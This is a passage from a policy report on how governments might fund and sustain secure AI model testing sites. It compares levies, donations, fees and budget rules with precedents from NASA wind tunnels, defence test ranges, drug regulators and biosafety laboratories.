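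0.02 × 0.7 × (5 − 1) − 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.007

The test is worth $7 million to the developer, about 1 per cent of what it is worth to society. If the developer would bear less than 9 per cent of the harm, the test would be worth nothing to it, because releasing the model after an alarm would cost it less than a delay. Developers will therefore pay for much less testing than society needs if the choice is left to them.

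The other principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Developers would then pay most of the bill, since they decide to build the models and earn money from them. The principle fits tests with classified data less well, because those tests help a government prepare for what a hostile state might do, and the developer may never see the results. It makes more sense for taxpayers to fund those tests.

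### Taxes

In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, argues that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. The article also reports that AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. Taxes paid for a team that could work that fast, but access to the model depended on Anthropic, which chose AISI as the only government body outside the United States to receive it.

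Tax funding can be steady but still too small. CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, although he believes CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed.

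Governments also influence the bodies they fund. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed CAISI's mandate to focus more on national security and foreign AI, as IFP notes. Voters can at least remove a government whose priorities they dislike, which they can't do with a company or a foundation. Government influence is probably most dangerous when a government hopes AI will bring growth and would rather not publish bad news about a large domestic developer.

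### A levy on developers

A levy is a compulsory payment by an industry, usually for a stated purpose. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.02 per cent of that investment would raise $145 million, enough to cover the yearly cost of the CAISI+ site. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $725 million, more than five times that cost.

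However, investment by those four firms is a poor measure of who creates the risk. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computers, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which would pay only indirectly, through the computers they rent. The computing used to train a model is a better measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes safety rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to rise over time. Belfield expects only a few companies to cross it, once or twice a year each. A levy could use the same threshold, but it would need to count computing used to improve a model after its initial training, or developers would shift more of their work to that stage.

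Revenue from a fixed-rate levy would rise and fall with the industry. If the levy raised $145 million in a boom and investment then halved, the site would receive about $73 million, well below its estimated running cost of $111 million. The testers would also have a financial interest in rapid growth, since a pause they recommended could cut their own budget. A government can avoid both problems by setting the total to be raised each year and dividing it among developers by size.

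A levy based on size pays for tests but gives developers no reason to make safer models. In the example, lowering the chance that a model is dangerous from 2 to 1 per cent would reduce expected harm to society by $500 million, yet the developer would pay the same levy. A charge that rose with the danger would reward the improvement, but because test results would determine how much developers owe, they would have good reason to challenge those results in court.

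A levy gives developers less influence than voluntary payments do, because they can't threaten to stop paying. They can still lobby over the rate. A government board like the one that oversaw the Huawei centre could help shield the testers from that pressure.

### Donations and a NIST Foundation

Donors can often act faster than Congress, and they can pay for things that government rules make difficult. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from companies and philanthropists to support parts of NIST, including CAISI. IFP thinks the foundation would suit large fellowship programmes and partnerships with industry. CAISI would still need public money for its core work.

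The bill may not pass. Its sponsors introduced it in the previous Congress and had to reintroduce it in the present one, which ends in January 2027. If it isn't law by then, they will have to introduce it a third time.

Donations suit fellowships better than a secure site. If a donor leaves, the foundation can appoint fewer fellows the next year, but a site can't dismiss half its guards. To protect the site against the donor later withdrawing, the donor would have to pay in advance. At 3 per cent interest, ten years of running costs at $111 million a year would take about $947 million today. With the $215 million set-up cost, the gift would total roughly $1.16 billion, a little more than Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gift to GiveWell.

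Donors also influence what gets studied. A philanthropist who worries mainly about engineered viruses will pay for tests on viruses, which is useful if the government has neglected them but otherwise wasteful. Gifts from developers are more troubling, because developers would be helping to fund the body that tests their models. The foundation could publish every gift, limit the share that comes from any one company, and spend developers' money only on work unrelated to their own products. Each rule would reduce what the foundation could raise, but the testing body would lose most of its value if people stopped seeing it as independent.

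### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab £200 million, according to the British government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, along with access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will contribute too.

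If serving their models costs developers 30 per cent of the list price (an invented figure), donating £200 million of credits costs them only £60 million. Developers also set the list price, so they can change how much work a pound of credit will buy.

The credits may be worth less than £200 million to the lab too. They come to about $268 million at the exchange rate in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. At the earlier estimate of $600,000 per model, that would pay for testing about 450 models, far more than any evaluator has the staff to examine. However, the lab's own research may use models more heavily than testing does.

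Free credits also affect which models people choose. If a rival's model is slightly better for a project but costs £50,000 in cash, a researcher with unused credits will probably stay with the donor's model. After a few years, the research lab's software and habits may depend on that model. Switching could then be hard when the credits run out, and the announcement gives no date for when that will happen.

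This matters less for the biosecurity lab than it would for a testing site, because the lab won't be judging its donors' products. A testing site could reasonably accept free use of a model for tests of that model, since the developer would otherwise be charging the testers to inspect it. It should be much more careful about accepting credits for any other use.

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" in AI. It quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Nothing in the article suggests that his move affected the gift. But few people understand both government and frontier AI, and many of them will work in both at some point, so written rules on gifts are safer than trust in individuals.

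### How full-cost fees drive users away

A site could also charge for each test. The Economy Act already lets one federal agency buy work from another, and IFP suggests that other agencies could use it to buy evaluations from CAISI. But IFP regards this as a stopgap that wouldn't fund even the limited version of the centre.

Fees are the least steady source of money for a site with high fixed costs. In an invented example, a site costs 100 a year to keep open and each test adds 1. To cover the full cost, the fee must equal the average cost per test, which is 3 if users run 50 tests a year (100 / 50 + 1), 3.5 if they run 40 and 5 if they run 25. When use falls, the fee therefore has to rise, which reduces use further.

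How far this goes depends on how users respond to the fee. Suppose they want 80 tests minus 10 for every unit of the fee. At a fee of 3 they want 50 tests, and the site breaks even. Then demand falls by 10 tests at every fee, perhaps because a developer has built its own isolated test room. Users now want 40 tests, so the site raises its fee to 3.5 to cover its costs, which cuts demand to 35. The fee rises again to 3.86, then 4.18, and after seven increases nobody wants a test. No fee could have covered the site's costs after the initial fall in demand. Even the best fee, 4, brings in 120 from 30 tests that cost 130 to provide.

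The site is still worth keeping open. If it charged only the extra cost of 1 per test, users would run 60 tests, worth an average of 4 each to them. After paying for the tests, they would gain a total of 180, which is 80 more than the fixed cost.

| Situation | Fee | Tests per year | Subsidy | Benefit minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demand falls, full-cost fee | 3 | 50 | 0 | 125 |
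| Before demand falls, extra cost only | 1 | 70 | 100 | 145 |
| After demand falls, full-cost fee | no fee covers the cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After demand falls, extra cost only | 1 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

If every 100 of tax costs the economy 120, as in the earlier example of a tax cut, the subsidy costs another 20. Charging users only the extra cost then yields 125 before demand falls, the same as the full-cost fee, and 60 afterwards, when the full-cost fee yields nothing. The subsidy's main advantage is therefore that it keeps the site open through a bad year.

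The example counts only what tests are worth to the people who order them. If a test is worth $7 million to a developer and $640 million to society, even a fee equal to the extra cost of running it may be too high. A government could then offer the test free, or require it.

### Memberships, queues and free tests

Economists worked through these choices for the space programme in the 1970s. Wolf, Harris and colleagues (1975), in *Pricing and Recoupment Policies for Commercially Useful Technology Resulting from NASA Programs*, compared six ways for NASA to charge, including full average cost, an entry fee and different prices for different customers. Stein and Wolf (1977), in *Pricing Policies for the Space Shuttle*, found that only two of their four main options led to efficient use of the shuttle, which were charging the extra cost of each flight and charging in several parts. They found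 the choice harder once they considered who would gain and who would lose.

A two-part charge could suit a testing site. After demand falls in the example, five developers could each pay 20 a year for membership and then 1 per test. The membership fees would cover the fixed cost, and because they don't depend on use, they wouldn't discourage anyone from running another test. If the developers are alike, each gains 36 before paying for membership, so all five should join.

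The developers probably won't be alike. If one small developer gains only 16, it will leave, and the other four will have to pay 25 each. Membership fees in proportion to size would keep the small developer in. A law that made membership compulsory would stop large developers leaving as well, but the fee would then in effect be a levy.

A low fee works badly when the site is full, because each test delays someone else's. In *Marginal Cost Pricing of Airport Runway Capacity*, Carlin and Park (1969) calculated that one more airliner at New York's La Guardia between 3 and 4 p.m. cost other users an average of $1,000 in delays, and a small private plane cost them more than $500. Carlin and Park proposed fees that would discourage the least valuable flights at busy times without raising the airlines' total bill. A testing site could charge more in the weeks before several expected releases and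 less for research that can wait. But willingness to pay is a poor guide to the urgency of a safety test, so managers should be able to move a model that looks dangerous to the front of the queue.

When tests are cheap, some of the people in a long queue may want tests that are worth little more than the fee, so the queue alone doesn't prove that a second site is worth building. Mumy and Hanke (1975) argue in *Public Investment Criteria* that governments need special investment tests for services that they give away or sell below cost. Before funding a second testing site, a government would need to estimate what the tests in the queue would change, as well as count them.

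### NASA's wind tunnels

Wind tunnels have much the same economics as a secure testing site. They are expensive to keep open, but each additional use is cheap, and aircraft designers need them at irregular times. The National Academies reports that in 1994 the National Facilities Study recommended charging American users of new tunnels for both direct and indirect costs. According to the study, this would make the most effective use of the tunnels. Yet the study found that pricing at existing sites "presents barriers", as the National Academies' *Appendix B* records, and recommended a uniform policy that would encourage companies and agencies to share.

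Ten years later, NASA's tunnels were in the situation the fee example describes. RAND's *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* (2004) examined 31 major facilities and judged that the country needed 29 of them. About a third had too few users. NASA expected facilities to recover their full costs and set prices from average cost. RAND warned that the underused ones risked "financial collapse".

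A little-used tunnel could still be good and necessary. All three supersonic facilities were technically competitive, but only one was well used. Computer simulation couldn't yet replace the tunnels, and engineers needed tunnel experiments to improve the simulations. RAND's later study, *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs*, found that use still varied greatly from year to year while the long-term need continued.

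RAND recommended shared financial support for the facilities most at risk. Running all the important ones cost about $130 million a year, which was less than 1 per cent of NASA's budget and less than half a per cent of what the United States spent on developing and testing aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. RAND put that spending at $32 billion to $58 billion a year. NASA also had a $128 million repair backlog, which is consistent with managers putting off maintenance first when money is short.

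Some wind tunnels closed before help arrived, including the two largest in the world, which were in a complex that NASA shut at its Ames centre in California. *Effect of the Proposed Closure of NASA's Subsonic Wind Tunnels* attributes the closures partly to full-cost recovery and discusses other reasons for the tunnels' declining use. So the fees contributed to the closures, but nobody has shown that the tunnels would have stayed busy without them.

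SpaceNews reported that the Air Force later leased the complex for $2 million to $4 million a year. An Ames manager said NASA would rather pay to use the tunnel occasionally than cover the whole cost of keeping it open. In effect, fixed annual payments from one long-term user had replaced the fees. A testing site could look for a similar user, such as a defence ministry that pays a fixed sum every year and lets others use the spare time.

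An AI site could lose its users faster than NASA's wind tunnels did. It might have only five large customers, so if one left, each remaining customer's share of the fixed cost would rise by a quarter. Developers can also run many tests themselves or hire a contractor, whereas few aircraft makers can build their own giant wind tunnel. But a government could require developers to use the site, which would keep demand up whatever the fee.

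### What users pay at US defence test ranges

The US Defense Department takes the opposite approach to NASA's at its missile ranges and other large test sites. Under DoD's *Major Range and Test Facility Base (MRTFB)* (2016), users from within the department pay only the direct costs caused by their own test, including labour, materials, electricity and anything the test damages. The sites' own budgets cover indirect costs, such as security, rent, routine maintenance and the replacement of obsolete equipment.

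Congress changed the system through section 232 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003. As a result, direct appropriations would pay for all the indirect costs of operating and maintaining the ranges from fiscal 2006, according to DoD's *Major Range and Test Facilities* (2005). The Senate's text, U.S. Congress' *HR 4546*, described the change as a transfer of testing money out of programme accounts. Congress presumably did this because a manager who has to pay a range's overheads from a weapon's budget can save money by testing the weapon less. Under the current rules, the ranges should operate without "inhibiting legitimate and valid testing".

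Outside users, including companies and foreign governments, pay different rates. Companies must pay all direct costs, and a range commander may also charge them some of the overheads. If the commander doesn't, the range must absorb them, because the rules forbid raising its appropriation to cover the overheads of outside work. This stops companies from gradually shifting their costs onto taxpayers. Users must also pay the direct costs of tests they cancel.

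Under the same rules, an AI site would recover very little from fees. Guards, rent and replacement chips would count as overheads, so users would pay only for electricity, damaged equipment and the staff time spent on their tests. A government agency would pay little to test a model, and the site would need a yearly appropriation to cover almost all its other costs. The rule on cancelled tests would be particularly useful, because without it a developer that postponed a release could leave the site's best chips reserved and idle for weeks.

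Managers can also lower users' charges by selling services separately. The Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Center offered only a full service, with first-class support for every test. A committee of the National Academies recommended letting customers buy only the parts they needed, which would bring in more users and make tests cheaper. At an AI site, experienced evaluators could bring their own analysts. The site should still supply the monitoring and the person who can stop a run, since a customer trying to save money might leave them out.

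Nobody knows how strongly AI developers would respond to a fee. *Implementing Variable Cost Pricing in the Transportation Working Capital Fund* (Vasseur, Pint and colleagues, 2021), a study of US military transport, recommends measuring how demand responds to prices before charging users only the extra cost of serving them. It also recommends estimating what the new billing system would cost to run. A new testing site could try different fees in its first two years, with a subsidy large enough to keep it open if the fees brought in too little.

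### Fees at drug and nuclear regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. The fee is now more than $4 million per application. The money let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to targets for review times. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

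The evidence on safety is less clear. The same auditors found that companies withdrew a slightly larger share of drugs for safety reasons after the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, but the FDA disputed their data. If their finding is right, the deadlines may have done more harm than the payments. AI testers who have only 30 days with a model face similar pressure.

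Fees also gave drug companies a say in the FDA's targets, which the agency negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the programme every five years. Companies can't buy an approval, but they can ask for faster reviews in return for their fees, and patients have less to bargain with. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for reviews above a minimum. This is a useful protection, because without it a government could take money from developers and cut its own contribution by the same amount.

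The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour of staff time, and it charges about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Applicants therefore pay more when a review is slow, and a small company with a new design may struggle to afford a long review. In 2024 Congress voted to cut the hourly rate by about half for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

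The yearly charge has the same weakness as a full-cost testing fee: when a reactor closes, the owners of the remaining ones have to share the cost. Congress capped the charge in 2018. But Congress also decides how much the NRC can spend, and the fees mostly reimburse the Treasury, so a company that dislikes a decision can't punish the NRC by withholding money. That makes this arrangement safer for an AI testing body than contracts with individual developers.

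### Sharing the cost among countries

A test that stops a dangerous release protects people in every country where the model would have been available, so each government has a reason to let others pay for testing. CERN deals with this by charging members according to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of all member contributions, and poorer members pay much less for access to the same accelerators.

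The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already exchange a lot of secret intelligence. If they shared the CAISI+ site in this way, the United States would pay roughly four-fifths of the cost, or $109 million a year, and Britain about a tenth, or $14 million. Britain would get access to a site it would struggle to afford alone. The United States would save only a fifth of the cost, or $27 million a year, and might decide that full control was worth more than that.

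The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, originally expected to spend about €5 billion and start experiments in 2016. By 2024 estimates had passed €20 billion, and the managers had moved the start of research to 2034. A member that had agreed to pay a tenth of the cost would owe more than €2 billion instead of €500 million. ITER's members mostly contribute parts made by their own industries, which helps each government win support at home but requires many separate suppliers to make components that fit together. A testing site should therefore ask its members for cash, and the agreement should say who pays if costs rise.

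Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" are much more ambitious than a testing site. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has estimated that a European institution to develop trustworthy AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is more than 80 times the yearly cost of the CAISI+ site, mainly because the institution would train its own frontier models.

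Belfield proposes a similar project led by the United States, in which allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. He argues that the largest training runs will become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. He would start with a pilot and increase the investment as members learned from it. Access to advanced chips and the models trained on them would give members a strong reason to join. A testing site can offer only its results. It could withhold them from countries that don't pay, but nobody gains if a country isn't told that a model is dangerous.

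Secrecy is a harder problem than how to split the costs. CERN can employ scientists from dozens of countries because it does no military work and publishes its results. A site that tests whether a model can help design chemical weapons would hold information that governments may refuse to share even with close allies. Each country would want to vet the staff and approve the building, and might demand a room that the others couldn't enter.

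The members could share a site for unclassified tests and run the secret ones at home, exchanging only the scores. But each would need its own protected computers. If each of the five countries equipped a room at an existing laboratory for $29 million a year, together they would spend $145 million a year, more than the whole cost of the shared site. Countries with few secret tests could ask an ally to run them, provided they trusted it with the questions.

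## How budget rules favour building over running

Most governments approve money for building a testing site separately from money for running it, and under different rules. A minister may therefore get money for the building easily but struggle to get it for the staff.

### Britain's two spending limits

The Treasury gives each British department two spending limits. The capital limit covers assets such as buildings and computers, and the resource limit covers day-to-day costs such as salaries and rent. A department can usually move money from resource to capital, but it needs the Treasury's permission to move money the other way. If AISI received £120 million of capital for a site, it would need that permission to use any of the money to pay the guards.

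The fiscal rules also make buildings more attractive. The rules Rachel Reeves set as Chancellor in October 2024 require taxes to cover day-to-day spending by 2029/30, but allow the government to borrow to invest as long as its net financial liabilities are falling as a share of GDP. Chancellors often change these rules, so they may have changed since.

Suppose the government borrows £120 million at 4.5 per cent for a building and chips that last ten years. Only the interest and a tenth of the purchase price count as day-to-day spending each year, about £17 million. If it spends the £120 million on ordinary salaries over three years instead, the full £40 million counts each year. The building looks less than half as expensive in 2029/30, the year that matters for the rule. Its running costs would change that, unless the site opened later.

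When day-to-day budgets are tight, though, departments can take money from capital budgets to support them. The National Audit Office found that the health department moved about £4.3 billion from capital to day-to-day spending between 2014/15 and 2018/19. By the end of that period, English hospitals had a repair backlog of £6.5 billion. A site that depended on a second capital payment, for example to replace its chips after four years, could lose that money in the same way.

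### How AISI's research counts

Since the mid-2010s the Treasury has counted research and development as capital, because international accounting rules treat the resulting knowledge as an asset. A researcher's salary can therefore come out of the capital limit. DSIT lists all of AISI's £60 million a year in its research budget, so most of it probably counts as capital. That makes the bias towards buildings weaker for AISI than for a hospital.

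However, the Frascati Manual, the international guide to what counts as research, excludes routine testing. Developing a way to measure a model's hacking skills should qualify, but running the same test on a twentieth model may not. A site that tests every new model on a fixed schedule could need more money from the resource limit than AISI does now. Its managers would also have a reason to favour new research over repeating old tests, even when a government most needs the repeats.

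Classifying the money as capital doesn't protect it from inflation. The table shows how much buying power AISI's flat £60 million a year would lose by 2029/30 at different annual rates of cost growth.

| Yearly rise in costs | Value of £60m in 2029/30, at 2026/27 prices | Total lost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £56.5m | £7.0m |
| 3% | £54.9m | £10.3m |
| 6% | £50.4m | £19.6m |

The highest figure is plausible if competition with AI companies pushes up salaries. With inflation at 2 per cent, AISI's budget in 2029/30 would be worth 16 per cent less than the £66 million it had in 2025/26. Some of DSIT's other budgets do better. The UK Space Agency's rises by 6 per cent over the same three years, about enough to keep up with that inflation, and the National Measurement System's rises by 11 per cent.

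The £120 million announced in October 2026 is many times larger than any of these losses.

### Paying in full in the United States

The US government has no separate capital budget. A dollar for a building counts the same as a dollar for salaries in the year Congress provides it. In 1999, a commission appointed by President Clinton decided against recommending a change.

Under the White House budget office's "full funding" rule, an agency should have all the money for a building, or for a part that is useful on its own, before it signs the construction contract. The rule is meant to prevent half-finished projects like the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress funded one year at a time and then cancelled. It also makes a new site look very expensive, because the full set-up cost falls in one year. At the midpoint of the CAISI+ estimate, CAISI would need $215 million that year, more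 than 20 times its 2026 appropriation. Spread over ten years at 3 per cent interest, the same cost would be about $25 million a year.

Agencies often rent to avoid this problem, since the rent on an ordinary office counts against the budget one year at a time. But the budget office treats a lease as a purchase if the owner builds to the government's special requirements and few private tenants would want the building. CAISI could probably rent space in a commercial data centre and have the rent counted yearly. A shielded SL-5 enclave would probably count as a purchase, so CAISI would need most of the money up front even if a private company owned the building.

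Full-funding rules also make it harder to build a facility in stages. A design or a power connection may count as useful on its own, but it is harder to make that case for a secure building without chips.

### Running a site one year at a time

US budget rules make it hard to start a site and don't guarantee money to run it. Congress votes on running costs every year, and when it misses the deadline, agencies usually get a stopgap that continues last year's funding and forbids new projects.

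Suppose a site opens on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year, and stopgap funding lasts until 31 March. In the previous year CAISI received $27 million, all for staff and ordinary tests. At that rate, it would get $13.5 million for the six months, while running the site and paying its staff would cost about $56 million. The site could stay closed until spring while its chips age.

Congress can add exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, to a stopgap funding bill. Akin's examples from the White House's latest list include $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines. A small testing site would compete for attention with projects that employ thousands of people in many congressional districts.

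If Congress can't agree even on a stopgap, much of the government closes. This happened for 43 days in late 2025, and part of the government closed for 76 days in 2026, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. A 43-day closure would take away about $13 million of the CAISI+ site's yearly funding for running costs. Guards would have to keep working because the site might hold model weights, but most testers would probably have to go home.

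### Money for new things

Politicians can still find money for construction, particularly outside the annual budget process. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in a one-off defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argued that this would give it more flexibility for large one-time investments. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring purchases to stay in annual spending bills. If running the infrastructure cost a tenth of its purchase price each year (an assumed share), those bills would grow by $4.6 billion.

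The National Science Foundation (NSF) builds major facilities from one account and runs them from its main research account, so the two budgets can diverge. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the construction account by 31 per cent and the research and education accounts by 58 per cent, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It also requested a separate $900 million for a new Antarctic research ship. Congress may reject the plan, which would give the NSF a new ship while cutting the account it uses to run its facilities.

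Appropriators look for savings in running costs too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* tells agencies to save on rent and utilities, among other overheads. A half-empty office can reasonably do this, but a secure site can't spend much less on power or guards without testing less or becoming more vulnerable to theft.

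### Heller's ratio

The economist Peter Heller studied this problem in developing countries in the 1970s. Foreign donors liked to pay for roads, schools and clinics but expected the local government to run them. Many governments couldn't, so roads broke up early and clinics ran out of medicine. In a 1974 paper on Kenya, Heller modelled a government that had to choose its investments within a limit on future running costs.

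*The Underfinancing of Recurrent Development Costs* (1979) compares projects by their running-cost ratio, which is the yearly running cost divided by the cost of building. The CAISI+ figures in the table are the memo's running costs divided by its set-up costs.

| Project | Yearly running cost per dollar of building cost |
|---|---|
| Paved roads | $0.03 to $0.07 |
| Feeder roads | $0.06 to $0.14 |
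| District hospitals | $0.11 to $0.30 |
| Rural health centres | $0.27 to $0.71 |
| CAISI+ | $0.43 to $0.56 |

Running costs are high relative to building costs when a project needs many skilled people in a fairly cheap building. At the midpoint of the estimates, running CAISI+ for two years would cost $222 million, slightly more than the $215 million needed to set it up. For a paved road, running costs would take at least 14 years to match the cost of construction.

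Heller's figures come from poor countries with low wages, so they are only a rough comparison. The CAISI+ ratio also includes scientists whom a government might employ even without a new site. Subtracting all staff costs, calculated with IFP's cost per person, lowers the ratio to between 0.19 and 0.31, similar to a district hospital's.

Dividing the money a funder has each year by the ratio gives the set-up cost of the most expensive site it can afford to run. At the midpoint ratio of 0.52, the administration's request of $27 million for CAISI would cover running a site that cost about $52 million to set up, roughly a quarter of the memo's midpoint. AISI's £60 million would cover running one that cost about £116 million. So if AISI spent its extra £120 million on a site like CAISI+, running the site would use up AISI's entire existing budget.

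The running costs of new sites can also crowd out the construction budget that paid for them. If a government spends 100 a year on building roads, and the ratio of annual running costs to construction cost is 0.05, running costs reach 100 a year after 20 years. For testing sites, with a ratio of 0.5, they reach that level after two years.

### Laboratories for dangerous germs

High-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous germs in rooms with sealed doors and filtered air, are probably the closest precedent for a site that has to contain what is inside and keep intruders out. The United States built many of them after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

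Many agencies paid for these laboratories, but none was responsible for deciding how many the country needed. In 2009 GAO called for a national strategy. Four years later it reported, in *Assessment of the Nation's Need Is Missing*, that still nobody had assessed the need. Without an assessment, the government couldn't tell whether it had too many laboratories or could afford to maintain them. AI testing could have the same problem, since CAISI, the NSA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon could each make a reasonable case for its own secure site.

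The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas studies animal diseases, including some that can kill people. An early government estimate put its cost at $451 million. It opened in 2023, years late, and cost about $1.25 billion. Better protection against tornadoes and escaping germs added to the cost. If the CAISI+ site's set-up cost grew by the same proportion, it would rise from $215 million to about $600 million.

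The Kansas site also needed operating money before it opened, and Congress provided about $42 million in fiscal 2019, four years ahead. In the meantime, the government had to keep the old laboratory on Plum Island, New York, running. A new AI site would probably also have to run alongside the old one for a while, because testers can't stop examining models for months while they move.

A finished building can also wait years for permission. In 2008, Boston University completed a laboratory that cost about $200 million, but legal challenges and safety reviews delayed work at the highest biosafety level until 2018. An AI site would need approval from security authorities and developers, though it wouldn't raise the same fears of an infectious leak. A ten-year delay would be longer than the working life of two generations of its chips.

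### Standby vaccine plants

In 2012 the US health department set up three centres that were supposed to make vaccines quickly in an emergency. Its first contracts were worth about $400 million and went to Emergent BioSolutions, Novartis and the Texas A&M University System. The centres were meant to do other work in normal times and switch to vaccines when the government needed them.

In 2020 the government agreed to pay Emergent $628 million, mostly to reserve space at its Baltimore plant for Covid-19 vaccines. The plant had little experience of producing on that scale and had to hire and train people in a hurry. In early 2021 workers contaminated ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. Regulators stopped production for months. Congressional investigators later found that almost 400 million doses' worth of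 vaccine had been wasted, and the government ended the contract in November 2021.

Officials warned in 2020 that Emergent lacked trained staff and needed close supervision. More regular orders might have kept an experienced workforce in place, although the company's poor quality control was also to blame. The former Novartis plant in North Carolina makes flu vaccine every year, which gives its staff steady practice, but the government didn't depend on it for Covid-19 vaccines the way it depended on Emergent.

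A secure AI site kept ready for a dangerous model would have the same difficulty. Its staff would need to practise on ordinary models with the real signing system and alarms. If the site had only 38 weeks of sensitive work a year, as in the earlier example, managers could fill the remaining weeks with drills and tests of openly available models. This would cost little extra once the site was open, but a budget committee might see it as make-work and cut the staff.

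### NIST's own buildings

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already struggles to maintain its buildings. In 2023 a National Academies committee reported that more than 60 per cent of NIST's research buildings fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. The cost of overdue maintenance had passed $800 million. Leaks, unstable power and poor temperature control were spoiling experiments, and the committee said these conditions reduced researchers' productivity by 10 to 40 per cent.

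If poor buildings had the same effect on IFP's equipped version of CAISI, they would waste $7 million to $28 million of the $71 million it would spend each year on staff and overheads. Testers who mostly use computers would presumably lose less than scientists with delicate instruments, but a power cut can still ruin a long test.

The committee recommended spending at least $300 million a year for 12 years on construction and major renovation. In fiscal 2026 NIST's construction account received $385.9 million, but Congress directed $257.9 million of it to specific projects, according to the House Science Committee. Most of these projects were for other institutions, including, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, a biomedical centre at Hood College and a design hub at an art college in Maryland. NIST had $128 million left for its own buildings, and the administration's request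 for fiscal 2027 would cut that to $87.8 million.

The backlog doesn't prove that NIST would neglect a new site. Developers would notice security faults there sooner than Congress noticed the disrepair of NIST's existing buildings, and they could withdraw their model weights. But maintenance is easy to postpone because the damage appears later. A common rule from the National Research Council is to spend 2 to 4 per cent of a building's replacement cost on upkeep each year. For a $215 million site, that is $4 million to $9 million. This is a small part of the running cost, but the upper figure is almost as much as CAISI's whole appropriation.

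### Authorising several years at once

One remedy is a law that authorises funding for several years. The largest current proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, and the money would not expire. CAISI could therefore save part of one year's funding for construction in the next.

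Two other House bills authorise much less: the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee has advanced, and the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

| Bill | Sum authorised | Total | When CAISI's authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | $300m | 3 years after enactment |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | $120m | 5 years after enactment |
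| American Leadership in AI Act | $10m, 2027 only | $10m | 6 years after enactment |

Only the first bill authorises enough to build the CAISI+ site. After spending $215 million on it, CAISI would have $85 million left, which would run the site for about nine months. CAISI would also need money for its existing work and for new duties under the bill, such as licensing independent auditors of AI companies. The $300 million fits IFP's equipped CAISI much better, because that would cost $252 million over the three years. The remaining $48 million would be enough for a secure room at an existing laboratory but not for a new site.

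Another problem is that CAISI's legal authority would expire about 18 months after the site opened, even if construction started as soon as the draft became law. Congress could renew it, but developers would have to decide whether to adapt their software to a site that might soon close.

The draft's fees may be its most useful provision for running costs. CAISI could charge large frontier developers and the licensed auditors enough to recover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. American agencies funded by fees can often stay open during a shutdown. But the power to charge fees would also end after three years, and it would make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests.

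Representative Obernolte hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it does not pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it when Democrats control Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make their timing uncertain. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money.

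### Loans and one-off funds

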